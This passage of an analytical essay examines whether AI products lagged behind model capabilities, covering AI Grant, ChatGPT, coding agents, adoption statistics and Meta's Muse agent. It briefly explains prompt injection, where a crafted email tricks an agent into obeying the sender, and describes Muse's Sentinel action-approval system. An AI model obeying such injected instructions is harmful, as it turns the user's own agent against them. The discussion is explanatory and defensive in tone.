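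The companies also had help that most startups didn't. Besides the credits and advisers, Friedman and Gross invested between $1 million and $100 million in startups separately from AI Grant, and could back the most promising ones again. Clark reported in *Andreessen Horowitz Is Building a Stash of More Than 20,000 GPUs* that the firm used chips in a similar way to win deals with sought-after startups. When investors compete this hard for the same companies, good founders are scarce for investors, but that doesn't mean too few people are building products.

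The programme's effect is hardest to separate from selection. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, had taken part in another startup accelerator, Neo, in 2019, so other people had already noticed his talent. He has also said that he and his co-founders "couldn't stay away" from AI coding, so they would probably have built Cursor without AI Grant. A better test would compare founders the programme accepted with those it narrowly rejected. If most of the rejected founders built similar products anyway, AI Grant mainly picked good companies. If many of them gave up and nobody else built what they had planned, the shortage was real and the money helped to relieve it.

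## How far the gap closed after 2022

ChatGPT is a much broader test of this industry-wide argument than AI Grant's portfolio. OpenAI built it on a model that had finished training in early 2022, most of a year before the launch, and people clearly wanted it. In March 2023, Thompson wrote in Stratechery that he had heard subscriptions were already bringing in at least $100 million a year, even though ChatGPT had no phone app yet.

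Friedman's view that GPT-3 had these abilities all along is only partly right. ChatGPT ran on a later model, from the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. People wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. People also ranked several of the model's own answers to each request. The researchers trained a scoring model to predict those rankings, then adjusted GPT-3 until its answers scored well.

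People who compared the results preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Tuning the full-sized version took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, so it probably brought out abilities more than it created them. Tuning still changed the model itself, and a better interface alone would not have had the same effect. But OpenAI had been selling access to tuned models since January 2022, and for ten months nobody outside the company used one to build anything like ChatGPT.

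Friedman and Gross were right that existing models had abilities people wanted and that few products used them. But ChatGPT came from a research lab, and the lab took much of the reward. This counts against their explanation for the missing products and their advice to fund founders. Thompson thought the market had pulled the ambition to be a consumer company "out of a group of researchers". Anyone building on another company's model also had reason to worry about losing access. In March 2023 OpenAI withdrew general access to Codex, the model family behind Copilot, though after an outcry it kept Codex available for researchers.

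### Which products needed better models?

Because AI research continued, nobody can directly test Friedman's estimate that GPT-4 and its rivals could support five or ten years of product work. A partial test is to check whether the models of 2022 and 2023 were good enough for the AI products that later found large markets.

| Product | When it caught on | Were 2022–2023 models enough? |
|---|---|---|
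| Code completion (Copilot) | 2022 | Yes |
| Image generation (Midjourney) | 2022 | Yes |
| General chatbots (ChatGPT) | 2022–2023 | Yes, after instruction tuning |
| Search with citations (Perplexity) | 2023–2024 | Yes, for a modest business |
| AI code editors (Cursor) | 2024 | Partly |
| Coding agents (Claude Code, Codex) | 2025 | No |
| Personal agents (OpenClaw, Muse) | 2026 | No |

The products that old models could support mostly produce output for a person to check, such as a line of code or a picture. Agents, which carry out a task in many steps with little supervision, needed newer models. This fits the reliability objection and Friedman's experience with natbot, his browser assistant, which GPT-4 barely improved.

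The sorting is biased against Friedman because it can only include products that somebody built. The table leaves out any good use for GPT-4 that nobody has thought of yet, which is the kind of product he was talking about. Prices also make the sorting harder, since a product that appeared in 2026 may rely on something GPT-4 could already do, but at a price no customer would have paid in 2023.

On the AI Grant site, Friedman and Gross suggested that chatbots might become tutors, friends or "remote employees". Chatbots in 2023 could make a fair attempt at tutoring, but they were far from able to replace an employee.

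Friedman and Gross had also asked how much of the work on Upwork a large model could do. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 real freelance projects, including design, animation and data analysis, and had people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The best agent succeeded on 2.5%, or about six projects. That result dates from late 2025, and agents have improved since. But the agents tested ran on much better models than GPT-4 and still failed at nearly all of the projects, so clever design could hardly have made GPT-4 do them unaided in 2023.

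### From code completion to coding agents

Copilot originally suggested the next few lines of code. A coding agent takes a request such as "fix this bug", reads the project, edits several files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with an agent it named Codex, after its older model. Programmers soon began giving these agents whole tasks.

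Friedman's remarks about Copilot don't establish how much of its improvement came from the model and how much from the work around it. Researchers have since come close to separating the two for coding agents. Their benchmark, SWE-bench, consists of real problem reports from open-source projects, and a system solves a problem if its code changes make a set of tests pass.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, tested GPT-4 Turbo with different ways of working on the same coding problems. When they gave the model some relevant files and asked for a fix, it solved 1.3% of the problems. It solved 12.5% when it could work through an interface designed for it, which showed files in short windows and rejected edits with syntax errors. On a smaller set of 300 problems, it solved 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with the special interface. This is good evidence for the overhang,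 because the model solved more than nine times as many problems on the full set without retraining.

The same group also compared models using the same simple agent, mini-SWE-agent, which gives every model nothing but a command line. On a cleaned-up set of 500 problems, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved about 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, solved about 74%. This gain isn't directly comparable with the earlier one because the problem sets differ, and labs had trained the newer models heavily on tasks of this kind. Still, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about three in four problems with almost no interface, while GPT-4 Turbo solved fewer than one in five with an interface built for it. For handing over whole programming tasks, the model was the main limit, and the strong version of the argument is wrong.

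Progress continued into 2026. Early that year, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that agentic coding had moved faster over the previous three to five months than the group had expected. It tracks the "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. One of the forecasters cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which raises the implied growth from about 4.5-fold a year to eightfold.

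In 2023 Friedman was less sure that better models would continue to be worth the cost of training them. When Patel asked him for the pessimistic case, he guessed that GPT-4 had cost about a hundred times as much to train as GPT-3. He said it was clearly not a hundred times as capable, and that he would be surprised if it were a hundred times as valuable. If progress had flattened out, product work would have become the main source of improvement, and his estimate of five or ten years would have been a real forecast.

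### How much code does AI write?

Friedman proposed one measurable test, the share of users' code that Copilot writes, and in March 2023 he told Patel that 95% seemed very likely. GitHub reported in *GitHub Copilot now has a better AI model and new capabilities* (2023) that the share was 27% at launch and 46% in February 2023, a smaller rise than Friedman remembered.

By 2026 the prediction looked good, at least at technology companies. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors in February that coding agents wrote about half of the company's code, which its engineers then reviewed. At the leading AI labs, AI now writes most of the code. Most programmers have not reached Friedman's figure of 95%, but he set no date for it, so the prediction isn't wrong.

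These percentages are hard to interpret, however. GitHub counted code in files where Copilot was switched on, while Alphabet's figure covered the whole company. The share can also rise without anyone typing less. If a programmer still writes 1,000 lines a month by hand and an agent adds 9,000 more, AI has written 90% of the code, though some of the 9,000 may be code that nobody would otherwise have written.

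Friedman offered this as a test of whether the models were learning to reason, so a pass is mostly evidence that models improved after 2022. It provides little evidence of how much the 2022 models could have done with better products.

### Who uses AI in 2026

The broadest measure of use is OpenAI's count of 1.2 billion weekly users, reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. That is roughly one person in seven worldwide, but it counts someone who asked for a recipe the same as someone who works with ChatGPT all day.

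Figures for work are lower. In a US Census Bureau survey, about a quarter of businesses said they had used AI in the past two weeks, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a Fortune article from December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup, which surveys employees, reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. Gallup's 53% is higher partly because "a few times a year" is an easy standard to meet, and partly because the Census Bureau counts each business once, regardless of its size.

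In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit at all, and that share was flat. Nearly two-thirds could not point to even a small gain.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave an explanation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that doesn't require the products to be missing, which is that people and organisations may be slow to adopt products that already exist. They separate the invention of a method from the building of products, individuals' decisions to use them, and the slow rearrangement of organisations around them. They compare this to the electric motor. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for one large motor gained little. Although motors were on sale throughout, the big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the building and the work to suit.

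Narayanan and Kapoor also warned against confusing the number of users with the amount of use. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast took nearly the opposite view, saying AI was diffusing "extraordinarily fast". That is hard to dispute if we count users, since ChatGPT is only four years old. The Gallup and McKinsey figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better, because most employees who use AI don't use it every day and most companies don't yet see an effect on their profits.

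If they are right, there could be a large gap between what models can do and what people get from them even without a shortage of products. A law firm might have an excellent research tool but still bill, train and review as it did in 2019, and more founders building products would not help it much.

OpenAI and Microsoft now talk about the overhang largely in these terms. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote at the end of 2025 of a "model overhang", meaning that models were improving faster than people could put them to use. In January 2026 OpenAI published *How countries can end the capability overhang*, on how unevenly people use existing AI tools. Both companies sell those tools, so they have an interest in telling customers to use them more. Sequoia Capital, a venture firm, has kept closer to Friedman's meaning. It called AI "so underpenetrated relative to the capability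 set available" that builders could expect a golden age lasting many years. Sequoia also has an interest in making this claim, because it invests in builders.

### The view from Meta

By then Friedman and Gross had moved from funding startups to working for an incumbent, Meta. *Meta Superintelligence Labs*, an organisation chart by Mann and Huang updated in January 2026, listed Friedman as co-leader of Meta's AI organisation with Alexandr Wang. Friedman is now its head of product. Gross said at the Stripe event in April 2026 that he was responsible for Meta's compute strategy.

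They described different obstacles there than they had in 2022. Friedman talked mostly about data. "The models are what they eat," he said, and many kinds of work were still under "fog of war" because nobody had made good training data for them. John Collison, Stripe's president, asked why AI still couldn't be trusted with a company's finances. Friedman thought it could learn, but someone would have to build realistic practice tasks, which is hard and needs good people. Programming had come first partly because such tasks were easier to create for it, and partly because the people who make AI already knew how to program. He expected more fields to catch up by the spring of 2027.

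This is a shortage of skilled work, as in 2022, but the work needed now is improving the model. A founder who knows accounting might do it well, but it is a different job from finding the right interface for a model that can already do accounts.

Gross was more worried about checking models' work. A lab can let a model attempt a programming problem a million times and keep what passes the tests, but nobody can try out a company's budget a million times. A person has to check the budget, which is slow for anyone who doesn't know the background. He also described employees running up large bills with agents. On inspection, he said, some of the output could have come from a smaller model and some wasn't really needed. That may be one reason heavier use hasn't shown up in more companies' profits.

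He dated businesses' fear about safety to the first three months of 2026, and Friedman's own habits suggest the fear is reasonable. Friedman had connected OpenClaw, a personal agent that can run programs and control other devices, to the cameras in his house. When it decided he was dehydrated, it told him to go to the kitchen and drink a bottle of water, then used the cameras to check that he did. But he would not let it read his email. Anyone can send an email, and a carefully written one can trick an agent into obeying the sender, a weakness known as prompt injection. He called such agents "quite unsafe". A company that reaches the same conclusion will delay using them, however good the interface is.

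In another of his stories, he bought a used skin scanner on eBay, found that its software wouldn't run without a missing security key, and had Claude Code write a replacement for about $100. In 2023 he had wondered to Patel whether cheap software would lead people to make more special-purpose tools. If it does, some gaps will close without a founder or a product, because anyone who wants a tool can ask an agent to make it.

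### Muse and the supply of computing

Meta's recent history is a fair test of whether product skill and a huge audience are enough. Meta had billions of users and, in Friedman, someone who had been thinking about AI products since 2020, but it evidently thought it needed better models too. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its AI systems from scratch before releasing a new model, Muse Spark. Its personal agent, Muse, came out in September, running on Meta's latest models.

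Much of the work on Muse was nevertheless product work. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), each user's agent gets its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud, with a browser the user can watch. A separate system, Sentinel, allows each action, blocks it or asks the user. Meta's executives knew that people who have to approve everything start approving without reading, so Muse asks about sensitive actions and carries out lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised. Copilot also had to contend with users' limited attention, but a careless approval in Muse can delete files.

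In *Muse's mission*, the developer Manton Reece (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had released all the same pieces a few months earlier. ChatGPT Work also gave users a computer in the cloud, "but no one knows about that". He blamed a poor name and OpenAI's failure to combine the pieces, and described Muse's model as merely good enough. If he is right, OpenAI, the company with the most popular AI product, had a small capability overhang of the kind Friedman described in 2022. But Reece wrote less than three weeks after the launch, and early attention doesn't prove that people will keep using Muse.

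The compute overhang that Friedman described in 2023 has given way to a shortage. At the Stripe event, he advised people to buy next year's computer now because prices would probably rise. Gross put spending on AI computing at just under 1% of world GDP. Data centres have since taken so much of the memory chip supply that the research firm IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29%, as Android Authority reported in December in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*.

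Scarce computing matters more for agents than it did for early Copilot, because an agent may work for hours on one request, while early Copilot produced a few lines at a time. Wang told Axios that most people should be able to use Muse for free, but that Meta charges the heaviest users $20 or $100 a month to help cover computing costs.
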